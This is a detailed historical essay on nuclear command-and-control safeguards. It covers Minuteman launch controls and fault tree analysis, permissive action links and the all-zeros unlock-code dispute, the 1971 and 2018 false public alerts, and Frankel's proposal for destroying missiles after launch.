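The committee observed that ships carry safety devices because of past naval accidents, but it thought the risks of missiles were too great to wait for accidents to reveal faults. The subcommittee wrote that the only fully effective test of the system would be the 600 missiles themselves, standing ready across the northern United States. It wanted the test program to look for unexpected behavior and to concentrate on periods of testing, when technicians bypassed some safeguards and electricity flowed through the launch equipment. It believed major accidents had happened most often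 at such times.

An accident at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota later fitted that pattern, because repairing an alarm meant to protect a missile from intruders brought people and tools to the missile. According to *Minuteman IB Broken Arrow* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016), a crew reported a fault in a silo's inner security alarm on December 4, 1964, and two repairmen went to fix it the next day. One pried out a fuse with a screwdriver, and there was an explosion in the launch tube.

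### Drawing the faults as a tree

The committee asked for more realistic estimates and a continuing search for ways the system could fail. At about the same time, H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis to search for possible failures in Minuteman's launch control system. Ericson (1999) dates it to about 1961, while IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* gives 1962. The method later spread to nuclear power, aircraft and chemical plants.

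An analyst starts with the event to be prevented, such as a rocket igniting under an open silo door, and works backward through its possible causes. If any one of several causes would be enough, an OR gate joins them. If several have to be present together, an AND gate does. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written in about 1963 for a later version of Minuteman, gives rules for calculating the result. At an OR gate, the failure rates add up. At an AND gate with two inputs, the combined rate is approximately:

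λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂)

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which the two parts fail, and τ₁ and τ₂ are how long each failure lasts before someone repairs it or shuts the equipment down. The times matter because one part has to fail while the other is still broken. The plan allowed 48 hours for a failure that normal maintenance would detect and repair. A failure that no monitor could detect counted as lasting the whole period between maintenance checks.

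Suppose two parts each fail on average once in 100,000 hours, and a launch requires both to be broken at once. If crews find and repair each failure within 48 hours, the chance of a launch in ten years is less than a tenth of one percent. If failures stay hidden for six months, the chance rises to about 7 percent, even though the parts are just as reliable. This is a good argument for the decoder monitor, which would have shortened the time a fault could stay hidden.

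The plan also dealt with the common mistake of treating failures with a shared cause as independent. If two barriers each fail once in a thousand cases, but one broken power supply can disable both, the chance of both failing may be close to one in a thousand, while multiplying the figures gives one in a million. Boeing warned that combining branches with a shared cause at an AND gate always makes the risk look too small, and told its analysts to find the shared causes and simplify the equations first.

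Fault trees addressed part of the committee's criticism because engineers had to search for ways a launch could happen, and others could check their work. But the trees could not include a way that nobody had thought of. Boeing's plan also assumed that failures were random and that the system began "properly connected and properly operated," so it did not cover someone using a stolen launch code.

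### The enable switch

The committee's main proposal was a barrier that would work even if the committee had misunderstood the rest of the system. Its first and simplest idea was to station an officer beside every silo. The officer would have watched the area, partly by closed-circuit television, and kept the firing circuit disconnected until an order arrived. Two such officers could have authenticated the order themselves and then checked with the launch control center that they had understood it.

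The Ballistic Systems Division objected to the cost and said the officers would need shelters as strong as the silos. It also feared that people would become careless about the other safeguards if they trusted an officer to prevent a launch. The committee took the first two objections seriously but thought training could deal with the third.

The committee then considered moving the officer farther away. One officer near a launch control center could look after ten missiles, and a wing commander could enable all 150 in his wing. Each step required fewer officers but put more cable between the officer and the missile, which made sabotage easier. The enable switches in the launch control center were a compromise. The committee listed their remaining weaknesses: they were in the same room as the launch officers, they depended on a long cable, they did not keep intruders out of the silo, and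 they worked through a motor instead of a person's hand.

The motor moved the safety switch that maintenance crews already used in the silo. A second switch kept launch signals from reaching the unit that stored votes and codes. The enable signals and launch orders traveled on separate networks, so a fault in one would not necessarily affect the other.

This was a strong defense against the decoder fault. If a random signal matched the fire code, the decoder would send its launch command, but the firing circuits would still be open. An accidental launch would also require the enable equipment to fail.

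The switch gave weaker protection against an intruder because it was fail-enabled, meaning that cutting a missile's enable cable would arm the missile. According to the proposal, the launch control center would receive no positive indication when this happened. An intruder who had stolen launch codes could therefore have bypassed the switch by cutting the cables.

The four-letter code word on the enclosure in each launch control center would let the wing commander or SAC decide when a crew could reach the switches, and a detector would report attempts to guess it. The subcommittee also recommended studying whether to move the switches to squadron or wing level, with particular attention to secret attacks.

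### Malmstrom in October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, Malmstrom Air Force Base entered the period the committee had warned about, between a squadron's first missile and its fiftieth. General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, ordered the wing commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch the first ten missiles.

Minuteman needed launch orders from two launch control centers, and the wing had only one. Andrus later said his men had to "kluge the system," or improvise a workaround. According to Hallsell, they wired the critical part of a second center's launch equipment into the first center. Two crews could then sit in the same room and turn four keys together.

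This kept the number of votes the same but defeated their purpose, because the two crews no longer judged an order separately. Four officers in one room would hear the same message and each other's opinions of it, and a gunman could threaten them all. No crew elsewhere could send an inhibit command. If the rule that allowed a sole surviving center to launch after six hours was already in place, one crew might have been able to launch the missiles by waiting, without the improvised circuit.

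The equipment was also new. The wing had accepted the missiles before the contractors finished their tests, and its maintenance crew had never seen a live nuclear warhead. SAC asked the Ballistic Systems Division to check whether the missiles might launch by accident. The missiles passed, but the Air Force still had crews close the heavy silo lids, disconnect the explosive charges that would open them, lock the lids by hand and set the safety control switch in each silo to "safe."

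The first missile went on alert at 3:07 p.m. on October 27, at a silo near Neihart, Montana, according to *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* (Hallsell, 2022). The other nine followed within five days. While the cables to their lids were disconnected, these missiles were much safer from accidental launch than the 1961 design. But they could not have met the requirement to launch within two minutes, because after a war order a maintenance crew at the silo would have had to reconnect the cable and drive away before the missile left.

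Even with the lid locked, if an engine had ignited in spite of the safety switch, the missile would have exploded in its silo with a nuclear warhead on top. The Fletcher committee had therefore asked for more analysis of whether the warhead would still meet the one-point safety requirement in a silo fire. Under that requirement, an explosion starting at one place in the warhead must not cause a nuclear detonation.

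Events at Malmstrom support the committee's warning, although no missile launched by accident. The Air Force put the system on alert without its separate crews and before its tests were finished, then protected it with locks and disconnected cables that did not depend on the network. Andrus remembered being nervous because 99 percent certainty that there would be no accidental launch was "not good enough." His figure was only an impression, but it implied a much higher risk than the tiny probabilities in the specifications. Nobody had calculated those probabilities for a squadron with one center and a borrowed circuit.

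### What the Air Force adopted

The switch that the Malmstrom crews set to "safe" in October 1962 had the same purpose as the one the committee had wanted to control remotely. Its use does not prove that the remote control was working, because crews could also set the existing maintenance switch by hand. The evidence for later missiles is better, because Boeing's plan for the WS-133B version includes a launch enable signal that the silo had to detect and a safety control switch in the firing system. The plan also lists faults in this equipment, such as a circuit that wrongly closes the switch, as possible contributors to an accidental launch.

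In the launch checklists Blair describes, crews also turned an enabling switch before their launch keys. The Air Force was already changing the silo equipment to erase the codes when the committee reported, and fault tree analysis became part of the Minuteman contracts. It is less clear whether the first missiles received the one-minute delay or the wheel monitor, or whether guards were ever able to reach a silo before an intruder did. The enable panel later required an eight-digit unlock code, and Blair and the Air Force disagreed about whether the digits had all been zeros.

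## Unlock codes for nuclear weapons and the all-zeros dispute

The first American nuclear weapons to get unlock codes were in Europe, not in Minuteman silos. Someone has to enter an unlock code before a weapon will arm or launch. The device on a warhead that checks the code is called a permissive action link, or PAL. The Kennedy administration wanted PALs because allied aircraft and missiles were carrying American warheads, with very few Americans nearby to prevent their use.

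### Token custody in Europe

After the Second World War, civilians held the United States' atomic bombs, even those meant for American forces. Wainstein and colleagues write that officials defended this arrangement rigidly at first but abandoned it surprisingly quickly as the military's needs and the Soviet threat grew. By 1960 the United States had also stationed weapons with its NATO allies. American troops formally kept custody of the warheads because the law did not let the government hand them over.

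In late 1960, five members of Congress visited more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries to see how the custody system worked. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) sent their report to Kennedy in February with a letter that called the system "fictional" and warned of unauthorized use. The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, said in a closed hearing in September 1962 that the United States had "just a token custody." He also worried about spies, saboteurs and rebellious officers in countries with unstable governments. The National Security Archive has published the hearing transcript.

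Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went on the trip. According to Gizmodo, he later recalled an airbase where German fighter-bombers were armed with American nuclear weapons. Agnew told an American guard to shoot at the weapons if he feared someone would misuse them. According to Holifield, Agnew also suggested an electronic lock with a master control held by Americans, and the laboratories soon began work on one.

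A second tour, in April 1962, found much the same conditions. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), a secret report by a State Department observer who visited ten sites, explains that the Americans at the Air Force sites accounted for the warheads but were not guards, and relied on allied troops to deal with intruders. The observer concluded that allied forces could "easily help themselves" to the weapons and launch them without American consent.

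The Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey worried the observer most. They stood upright with their warheads attached, three to a site, and could launch within fifteen minutes. An American officer in the launch van wore the keys needed to fuel and fire them. Anyone who overpowered him could eventually have reached the electrical circuit behind the locks. The Defense Department was considering a combination lock instead of a key, but the observer thought this would only delay an intruder.

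The Americans could not reach the Jupiter warheads without allied help, because allied crews operated the equipment that lowered the missiles. To prevent a launch, the Americans could have shot holes in a missile to drain its fuel or wrecked the launch equipment with a grenade. Either would have kept the missile on the ground, but unauthorized people might still have taken the warhead. The observer called American custody of the warheads "essentially symbolic."

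### Kennedy's order

The National Security Archive says that Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit locks. On May 29, 1962, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reviewed the options in a memorandum. A week later Kennedy attached the memorandum to his order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

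Wiesner described four aims that a lock might serve, each harder to achieve than the one before:

- stopping a single deranged person
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- keeping American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or in battle
- making a weapon useless to a foreign power or an organized group that had seized it

He thought existing precautions already met part of the first aim. The last aim would remain impossible to achieve until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass its lock.

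The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for the warheads, recommended an electromechanical lock with a preset number for most bombs and for longer-range missiles. Bombs that could not be fitted with this lock at short notice would have a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. Troops would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents, and would do the same for short-range missiles and nuclear artillery shells. The plan had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a very small nuclear weapon that might have to go close to the front, where an enemy was most likely to capture it.

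Kennedy chose the widest of Wiesner's five options, which covered every weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those for American forces and for carrier aircraft in European waters. Wiesner expected it to cost $23.4 million and take until August 1964. The narrowest option, at $2.9 million, would have covered only the Jupiters and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority in March of that year.

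The Joint Committee had proposed the locks, but it thought Kennedy's order went too far. It saw no reason to risk a delay with weapons that were entirely in American hands. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed. He told the September 1962 hearing that a hurried device could leave commanders "disarmed in effect." Communications would be poor in a nuclear war, and American troops might be unable to use their weapons if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the code. The committee had found reason for this concern at one base, which relied on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris.

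In answer to this objection, Wiesner wrote that commanders could keep the combination at any level they liked, and could even give it to the American custodian beside the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready for use as it had been without a lock, but no more tightly controlled. How much a lock restrained anyone therefore depended on who had the combination, which an inspector could not learn by looking at the lock.

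Kennedy's order did not cover Minuteman missiles, which were based in the United States and operated by American crews. In August 1963, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed any decision on locks for the missiles until officials had considered a feasibility report.

### From combination locks to coded electronics

A mechanical lock on the outside of a bomb could do little more than delay someone with tools. Wiesner wanted future locks to be built into the weapon's electronics, and designers moved toward that approach. Bellovin (2004), a computer security researcher who has studied PALs from public documents, quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing one to removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

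Later PALs also made guessing much harder by using longer codes and locking after a limited number of wrong tries. At one try every ten seconds, a thief could go through all 10,000 combinations of a four-digit lock in about 28 hours. If the code had six digits and the lock shut down after ten wrong tries, the thief would have one chance in 100,000 of opening it. The mechanical decoder in the 1961 Minuteman design did not limit the number of wrong tries.

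A permissive action link (PAL) protects against unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. It does not prevent theft, and a thief with enough time could still take the weapon apart for its nuclear material. It also does not protect against people who hold the code and use it by mistake or on a false order. Splitting the code into two parts, which War on the Rocks mentions, keeps either holder from acting alone, but two people who believe the same false order will still combine the parts.

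People often use "PAL" for any code in a launch system, which has confused the argument about Minuteman. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, distinguishes a PAL, which is inside the warhead's tamper-resistant barrier, from a "use control system," which governs the missile. A code that only blocks the missile's launch would not protect a warhead that had been removed from the missile. By this definition, the code on Minuteman's enable panel was not a PAL.

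Bellovin also argues that PALs were a defense against capture and had nothing to do with American launch officers. The Wiesner memorandum does not support such a sharp distinction, because it lists preventing unauthorized use by "our own" forces among the possible aims. Still, most of the pressure for locks came from fears about allied bases, which may help explain why Minuteman got them later.

### Eight zeros

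Minuteman launch control centers eventually had a panel with eight small wheels for entering a code. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, claimed that SAC had set the wheels to 00000000 and left them there until 1977. He said that his crew's checklist required them to make sure no one had accidentally dialed in any other digit. Former defense secretary Robert McNamara was outraged when Blair told him, because he believed he had personally seen to it that the missiles had working locks.

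The story attracted wide attention in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported the military's reply: "A code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman. According to Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020), the military also said in its reply that a launch required codes not stored in the control centers.

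Blair had firsthand knowledge of only part of the period. The National Park Service says he served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, when he was responsible for ten Minuteman II missiles and a backup for 40 more. In 2015, however, he answered the Air Force using its own documents, comparing manuals from before and after 1977 and quoting a declassified SAC history of that year.

| | 1973 manual | 1978 manual |
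|---|---|---|
| Normal setting of the wheels | 00000000 | A pattern of P's and 7's |
| What the crew did to unlock the missiles | Turned the enable switch | Dialed in an unlock code, then turned the switch |
| Source of the code, according to SAC's history | Already in the launch control center | Arrived with the launch order |

Blair wrote that the 1978 manual was the first in a series going back to 1962 to mention unlock codes. He accused the Air Force of describing the later procedure to Congress as though it had been in place throughout the 1970s. The SAC history supports him on this point, since it says that SAC had to remove the enable code from the launch control center to end the center's "independent launch capability."

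Even so, the Air Force's denial may be literally true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available for the command to the missiles. The panel probably held the real code already, and the zeros on the wheels let it through. If the code had been all zeros and known to every crew, SAC would have had little to remove in 1977.

The missiles' equipment fits this explanation. *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training*, an account of Minuteman crew duty, describes a decoder inside each missile that held its own code. Crews tested the decoder daily with a different code, which moved the mechanism to just short of the armed position. The missiles may therefore never have received a code of eight zeros, which is the only claim the Air Force denied.

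A stored code would have given some protection against an intruder who tapped the cables and tried to send his own enable command, but none against the crew, or against a gunman who had captured their post and forced them to turn the switch. The crew or the gunman would still have needed the launch keys and, for an immediate launch, a vote from a second center, but they needed nothing from higher command to unlock the missiles. The evidence strongly favors Blair on that point, which matters most for civilian control.

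### Why SAC might have wanted zeros

Blair says SAC worried much less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock that might interfere with an authorized one. SAC's fear was another case of the always/never problem, and it was as reasonable for Minuteman as when Lemnitzer raised it about the locks in Europe.

The evidence that SAC deliberately defeated the lock is weaker than the evidence about the panel. Blair cited no order or memorandum that explained the zeros. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar quoted in Commonplace Facts, agreed with Blair that SAC had generally resisted technical safeguards, but that does not prove it chose to defeat this lock. The Defense Department had still not decided on locks for Minuteman in August 1963, so engineers may have provided the wheels before anyone had agreed to use them. McNamara's memory counts against this, though he was recalling events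 from some forty years earlier.

Accounts also differ on why SAC changed the panels in 1977. In his 2004 column, Blair linked the change to an article he had published that year with Garry Brewer, which warned that terrorists might seize a launch control center. According to the SAC history he quoted in 2015, SAC wanted to let one member of a two-person crew sleep during a shift and needed a technical barrier to make up for relaxing the two-person rule. Blair says the aim was to manage with fewer crews and save money. The article may have contributed to the change, but the quoted passage does not mention it.

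Blair adds that crew members had been sleeping on duty for years in violation of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force had ignored the violations. The rule and the enable panel had therefore failed in much the same way. Both remained officially in force long after the people who worked with them every day had found an easier way to do the job, so senior officials could go on believing in safeguards that no longer restrained anyone.

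Routine inspections might not have exposed the problem. When a new crew took over, it checked the seals on the enable panel and switch for signs of tampering. The daily test confirmed that the decoder in each missile worked. A panel set to zeros could pass both checks. An inspector would have had to check whether a crew could unlock its missiles without hearing from anyone outside to find the weakness.

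### Submarines

American missile submarines could launch without an unlock code from outside for even longer. Holifield's 1962 objection to locks on weapons aboard American ships concerned a plan for bombs on aircraft carriers, but his argument applied even more strongly to submarines, since no foreign soldier could get near their missiles. A submerged submarine is also hard to reach by radio, so a code from shore might not have arrived.

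The Navy relied on the crew instead. A launch required the captain, other officers and sailors at several stations to do their parts, a much larger version of the two-person rule. One disloyal officer could not fire the missiles alone, but a crew acting together could, and perhaps so could a captain who convinced the others that a false order was genuine.

In the 1990s the Navy began keeping a key needed for firing in a safe on board the submarine, with the combination sent in the launch order. Public accounts still describe this arrangement, although the Navy releases few details. The safe is a weaker barrier than a code inside the warhead, because a crew with tools and enough time might be able to force it open. By public accounts, a British submarine crew can still launch without a code from shore, so its missiles would remain usable if an attack had destroyed the government in London.

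## Alerts and missiles that could not be called back

An unlock code can block an order only until people or machines have acted on it. Taking the order back after that requires a cancellation message that reaches everyone who received the order and convinces them that the cancellation is genuine. On February 20, 1971, a civil defense office in Colorado sent American broadcasters a false alert and then needed about 40 minutes to send a valid cancellation. The United States did not equip its deployed nuclear missiles to receive a cancellation in flight.

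### The wrong tape

The Emergency Broadcast System (EBS) replaced an older radio warning scheme in 1963. It was meant to warn the public of an emergency and put the president on the air within five minutes of a White House alert. *The EBS fiasco* (1971), a report in the trade magazine Broadcasting from the week after the false alert, describes how the system worked. Alerts went out mainly by teletype on the wires of two news agencies, the Associated Press (AP) and United Press International (UPI). About 2,800 stations could stay on the air in an emergency, and the rest had to shut down. Every three months, each station received a sealed envelope with new code words so that its staff could check whether a message was genuine.

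The National Warning Center sent the alerts. It shared a complex with NORAD but belonged to the Army's civil defense office. Every Saturday morning and Sunday evening for ten years, its operators had sent a test over the same wires by feeding a punched paper tape into a transmitter. On February 20 the operator was W. S. Eberhart, a civilian with 15 years at the center. He picked up the tape for a real alert, which the center kept next to the test tape, according to Hoffbeck (2020). "I can't imagine how the hell I did it," Eberhart said afterward. Daily Kos' *On This Date in 1971 America Braced for a Nuclear Attack* gives the time as 9:33 a.m. in Washington and says the message reached 5,000 radio and 800 television stations.

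The message carried the correct code word for the day, "hatefulness." In an eyewitness account published by the Goethe-Institut, an employee in the newsroom of Channel 44 in Chicago opened the sealed red envelope with shaking hands and found two words listed for the date, "hatefulness" to start an alert and "impish" to end it.

The code word correctly proved that the sender had the list, but not that anyone had ordered an alert. Only the president had the authority to activate the system, but one clerk could send everything the stations were told to check.

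### Forty minutes

The Chicago radio station WGN was the primary station for its area, and its staff followed the procedure step by step. Its log, converted here to Washington time, supplies most of this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:33 | The warning center sends the false alert |
| 9:36 | WGN has the complete message from both news agencies |
| 9:38 | WGN's staff match the code word |
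| 9:40 | They check it again with the engineer at the transmitter |
| 9:44 | WGN starts its recorded emergency announcement and sends a signal to switch on emergency receivers at other stations |
| 9:46 | UPI tells its customers that the alert is an error, and WGN stops |
| 9:59 | The warning center sends a cancellation with the wrong code word |
| 10:13 | A cancellation arrives with the right one |

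Even this careful station took 11 minutes to get the alert on the air, more than twice the time the system allowed.

The warning center's staff realized their mistake within minutes but could not find the word they needed to cancel the alert. Blakemore, writing for History.com, counts six failed attempts. The message at 9:59 repeated "hatefulness," the word for starting an alert. Canceling seems to have been harder because the staff had to put the cancellation together under pressure, while the alert was already on a tape.

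A station that followed the rules had to ignore that message. The rule was sensible because by 9:59 everyone who had read the alert knew the word "hatefulness." If the same word could also end an alert, anyone with access to the wire could have called off a real one by copying it. Requiring a separate word protected against false cancellations but made a true one harder to send.

WGN relied on UPI's notice and returned to normal programs 27 minutes before the valid cancellation, with the codeword "impish," arrived. Under a strict reading of the procedure, it should have kept telling Chicago about a national emergency until then.

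### Why most stations did nothing

Most stations never broadcast the alert. At some, nobody in the newsroom saw it until someone carried it upstairs, together with the notice that it was an error. Others read it and doubted it. A few put it on the air, including WOWO in Fort Wayne, Indiana. Carlson's *The emergency broadcast alert of 1971 that wasn't* recounts that the WOWO announcer Bob Sievers told listeners the government had activated its emergency procedure without explaining why, and begged them to stop telephoning the station. Hoffbeck writes that radio listeners in North Dakota spent 18 minutes fearing a nuclear attack.

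Those who doubted the alert looked for other signs of an emergency. At WNBC in New York, the bells that should have accompanied a real alert had not rung. At WABC, the network was not sending emergency reports. The major stations in Washington had a direct line to the White House, and nothing had come over it. An engineer at KFWB in Los Angeles tuned to the area's primary station and heard it retract the alert. WTIC Alumni Site, a page by former employees of the Hartford, Connecticut, station, records that WTIC also checked and stayed with its normal programs.

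These checks worked because the alert was false and all the other lines were working. In a real attack, a line to the White House might be silent because a missile had destroyed one end of it. John Bower's roll call for Minuteman had the same weakness.

Stations in New York most often said they had dismissed the alert because it came exactly when the weekly test was due. One executive called the odds against a real emergency at that moment "astronomical." This was good reasoning that morning, because the stations had received about a thousand such messages, two a week for ten years, and every one had been a test. But they would have dismissed a real alert at that hour on any Saturday for the same reason, and the Soviet Union could have learned the schedule. Senator John Stennis, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained that the tests had become so routine that stations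 no longer gave a possible catastrophe the attention it demanded.

Executives at another New York station, WOR, said they might have switched to emergency programs if the message had come during something like the Cuban missile crisis. They would have had no better evidence that it was real, but they would have been more ready to believe it, at a time when a public panic could have done the most harm.

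### Moving the tape

The head of the warning center moved the real tape to a desk drawer that was, according to Hoffbeck, five feet from the transmitter. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, sent a questionnaire to every station. It also stopped the news agencies AP and UPI from passing alerts along automatically. From February 27, their editors had to confirm an alert with government officials before sending it on. This reportedly took about one of the five minutes that the system allowed.

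Both changes made a false alert less likely, but neither would have helped the center cancel one. Later federal procedures, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, included a reminder to check for the proper tape. Operators were also to confirm the alert with AP and UPI by telephone while the teletype message was going out, which was faster than confirming it first. A manual in the same files, which replaced one from October 1972, covers ending an alert as well as starting one.

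On Sunday, the day after the false alert, the warning center could not send its usual evening test because a technical fault kept it from getting control of the AP wire. A repair aimed only at preventing false alerts, such as more checks before sending, could have made it more likely that intended messages would fail to go out.

Hawaii's emergency agency had much faster equipment in 2018 but took almost as long, 38 minutes, to correct a false missile alert. At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, an officer who thought a drill was real picked the live missile alert template from a menu, clicked "yes" when the software asked him to confirm, and sent the warning to phones, radios and televisions across the state. All Hawaii News' *Full report -- FCC preliminary findings on Hawaii false missile alert* (2018) reprints the FCC's timeline. By 8:10 the agency had told the military and the Honolulu police that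 there was no missile. At 8:12 it canceled the alert, which stopped the equipment from sending it again but did not notify people who had already received it. The agency posted a denial on social media at 8:20, decided at 8:27 which type of official message to use, and sent the correction at 8:45. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, FCC official McGinnis (2018) testified that the agency's checklist had no procedure for correcting a false alert. She also said that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, since only one person had misunderstood the drill. Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress that the agency had since begun to require two people to approve both tests and live alerts.

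### A button for test missiles only

Engineers have long known how to stop a missile in flight. When the United States tests one, a range safety officer watches its course and can destroy it by radio if it goes astray. Space launches have the same safeguard, and an officer used it to blow up the boosters after the explosion aboard the space shuttle Challenger. Missiles on alert had no such device. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who explains that SAC refused to install one because the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in midflight. General Power, the SAC commander during the Cuban missile crisis, thought that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would give enemy agents a chance to "dud" the weapon. Minuteman's designers had limited the inhibit command because of much the same fear.

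Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought engineers could overcome this objection. His one-page magazine article *Post-Launch Missile Control Could Prevent Accidental War* (Frankel, 1988) raised the idea, and *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) gave a design. He named the device a destructive action link, after the permissive action links that lock warheads.

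Frankel also argued that the two superpowers had already promised something like it. On September 30, 1971, seven months after the false broadcast alert, they signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. If one side's weapon was involved in an accident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, that side would make "every effort to take necessary measures to render harmless or destroy such weapon." Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and its contractors and asked former officials, including Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, but found no official study of how to render harmless or destroy a missile in flight. The promise was weaker than he implied, though, because a government could make every effort with the means it had, and the sentence he quoted did not oblige it to build new ones.

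### How the destruct system would work

Frankel's system first had to detect an unauthorized launch. Sensors at the silos or circuits in the launch control center could report it, and the infrared satellites used to spot Soviet launches could also spot American ones. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for the satellites to detect, so he proposed fitting each one with a small transmitter to signal its launch.

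Frankel argued that the people with authority to order a launch also had to decide whether to destroy a missile, because only they could define an unauthorized launch. If the president's authority to launch passed to a lower commander, the authority to destroy had to pass with it. At any level without launch authority, he wanted the operators of the launch equipment kept apart from the operators of the destruct equipment.

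The signal would usually have to go by satellite, because the missile would soon be beyond the horizon. Frankel calculated the power the satellite's transmitter would need:

P = 100 × 4πR²kTΔν / (Gσ)

R is the distance from the satellite to the missile, about 42,000 kilometers. The term kTΔν is the radio noise in the missile's receiver, G is how much the satellite's dish concentrates its beam, and σ is the effective area of the missile's antenna, about eight square centimeters. The factor of 100 makes the signal ten times stronger than the noise and leaves another factor of ten for losses. Frankel allowed ten minutes to send 50 different codes six times each. The required power came to about 12 watts, less than many light bulbs use. The satellites would be expensive, as would fitting an antenna and a receiver to the re-entry vehicles, the shells that carry the warheads back through the atmosphere.

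Destroying the missile was harder than signaling to it. The cheapest method would be to disarm the warhead by radio, but the country under the missile would see no difference on its radar and might fire back. Explosives on the booster, like those on test missiles, would work while the engines were burning, but the engines might burn out before anyone had detected the launch, judged it and sent the order. A conventional explosion during the long middle of the flight, above the atmosphere, might destroy the warhead, but a hostile country could fake one and let the warhead fly on. Frankel's most convincing proof was to set off the warhead in space, at very low power, so that the other side's satellites could detect the X-rays.

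The stop command therefore had to work on the missile and also persuade a frightened government within minutes that it had worked. Frankel wanted the launching country to pass on the missile's exact time, position and path at once over a direct link. He also suggested that the two countries share the relay satellites, each with its own sealed equipment on board.

### Could an enemy send the signal?

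Frankel proposed a code of 32 binary digits, which gives about 4.3 billion possibilities, and a receiver that would accept only a limited number of tries. An enemy who guessed 100 times would have about a one in 43 million chance of hitting the code for a given missile. The 1961 Minuteman decoder did not limit the number of tries.

Interception was a more serious threat, because the code had to change from time to time, and each new one had to travel between the missile and the control center. Frankel's answer was a one-time pad, a random key that both ends hold in advance and use only once. The sender compares the code with the key digit by digit and writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ:

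| | |
|---|---|
| New code | 011010 |
| Secret key | 110110 |
| Sent over the line | 010011 |

The receiver compares the transmitted number with the same key to recover the code. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the code, because every possible code could have produced that number with some key.

A one-time pad does not protect against a spy inside the control center. Frankel admitted that nobody could eliminate this risk. A spy at one missile field could betray only a small part of the force, but higher headquarters would hold the codes for many missiles in one place. Frankel suggested storing the codes in separate centers and splitting each one, so that a thief would need pieces from several places.

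Frankel's main reply was a second code that would permanently disable the destruct receiver. The control center would send it after a legitimate launch, or before one if the decision was final, so that a stolen destruct code would be useless. Bundy had told Frankel that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk," and Frankel thought the disable code made that assurance possible.

The disable code is a good answer to most of SAC's objection, because an enemy would have to both steal the destruct codes and block the disable code to bring down an authorized strike. But the disable code is one more message that has to arrive during a nuclear war. Frankel considered keeping it high in the chain of command even when launch authority had passed down, so that senior officials could still destroy a missile that a junior commander had fired by mistake. If an attack had killed those officials,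 the surviving commanders could not protect their missiles from a stolen destruct code.

The equipment might also fail on its own. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they disliked the idea mainly because it would make the weapons more complicated and less reliable. They disliked unlock codes even more, because a destruct link would at least leave a captain free to fire, and he would no longer be responsible for what happened to the missile afterward. Frankel hoped the Navy might accept his device even though it had refused locks, but he acknowledged that locks would cost much less.

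### The temptation to launch early

A destruct system might also change how readily a president would launch missiles. Frankel calculated that it would give leaders who launched on warning about 20 more minutes, while the missiles were in flight, to judge whether the attack was real. He saw this as a possible benefit because it would make a threat to launch on warning more believable. He also mentioned the worry that a leader might fire missiles as a bluff and count on destroying them later, but thought that 40 years of nuclear history made this unlikely.

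That history is weak evidence, because no leader in those 40 years had missiles he could call back. A larger problem is that Soviet satellites and radars might detect the launch long before the Americans had finished checking their own warning. Soviet leaders would then face the same choice with even less time. Destroying the American missiles 20 minutes later would not stop any missiles the Soviets had already fired in reply. The system makes much more sense for one missile launched by accident than for a large force launched on a false warning.

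More recent accounts of American safeguards focus on the time before launch. An article from the Arms Control Association, which cites Air Force safety rules from January 2023, argues that the required safeguards make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one. But Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, writes that the command system was designed to "speedily enable, not block" a strike ordered by the president. These views can both be correct, because the Air Force's safeguards stop a launch that lacks a valid order, and an order from the president is valid even if he is mistaken. Blair adds that the Pentagon would send such an order to the launch crews and the other nuclear command posts at the same time, so a general who thought it was wrong would learn of it no sooner than the crews.

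### Who may cancel, and with what proof

The valid cancellation in 1971 and the correction in Hawaii each took longer than a missile's flight of about 30 minutes, so a recall that slow would have come after the warhead landed. In both cases the staff knew within minutes that they had made a mistake, but spent most of the delay looking for the right word or the right form of message. Whoever prepares an order that might be wrong can also prepare its cancellation and have people practice sending it.

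How much proof a cancellation should require depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. UPI had no authority to end a national alert, and an enemy with access to its wire could have sent the same notice. But if the notice had been false, WGN could have resumed the alert after losing a few minutes. Its staff could also check the notice by telephoning other people and listening to other stations. WGN was therefore probably right not to insist on a strict code word.

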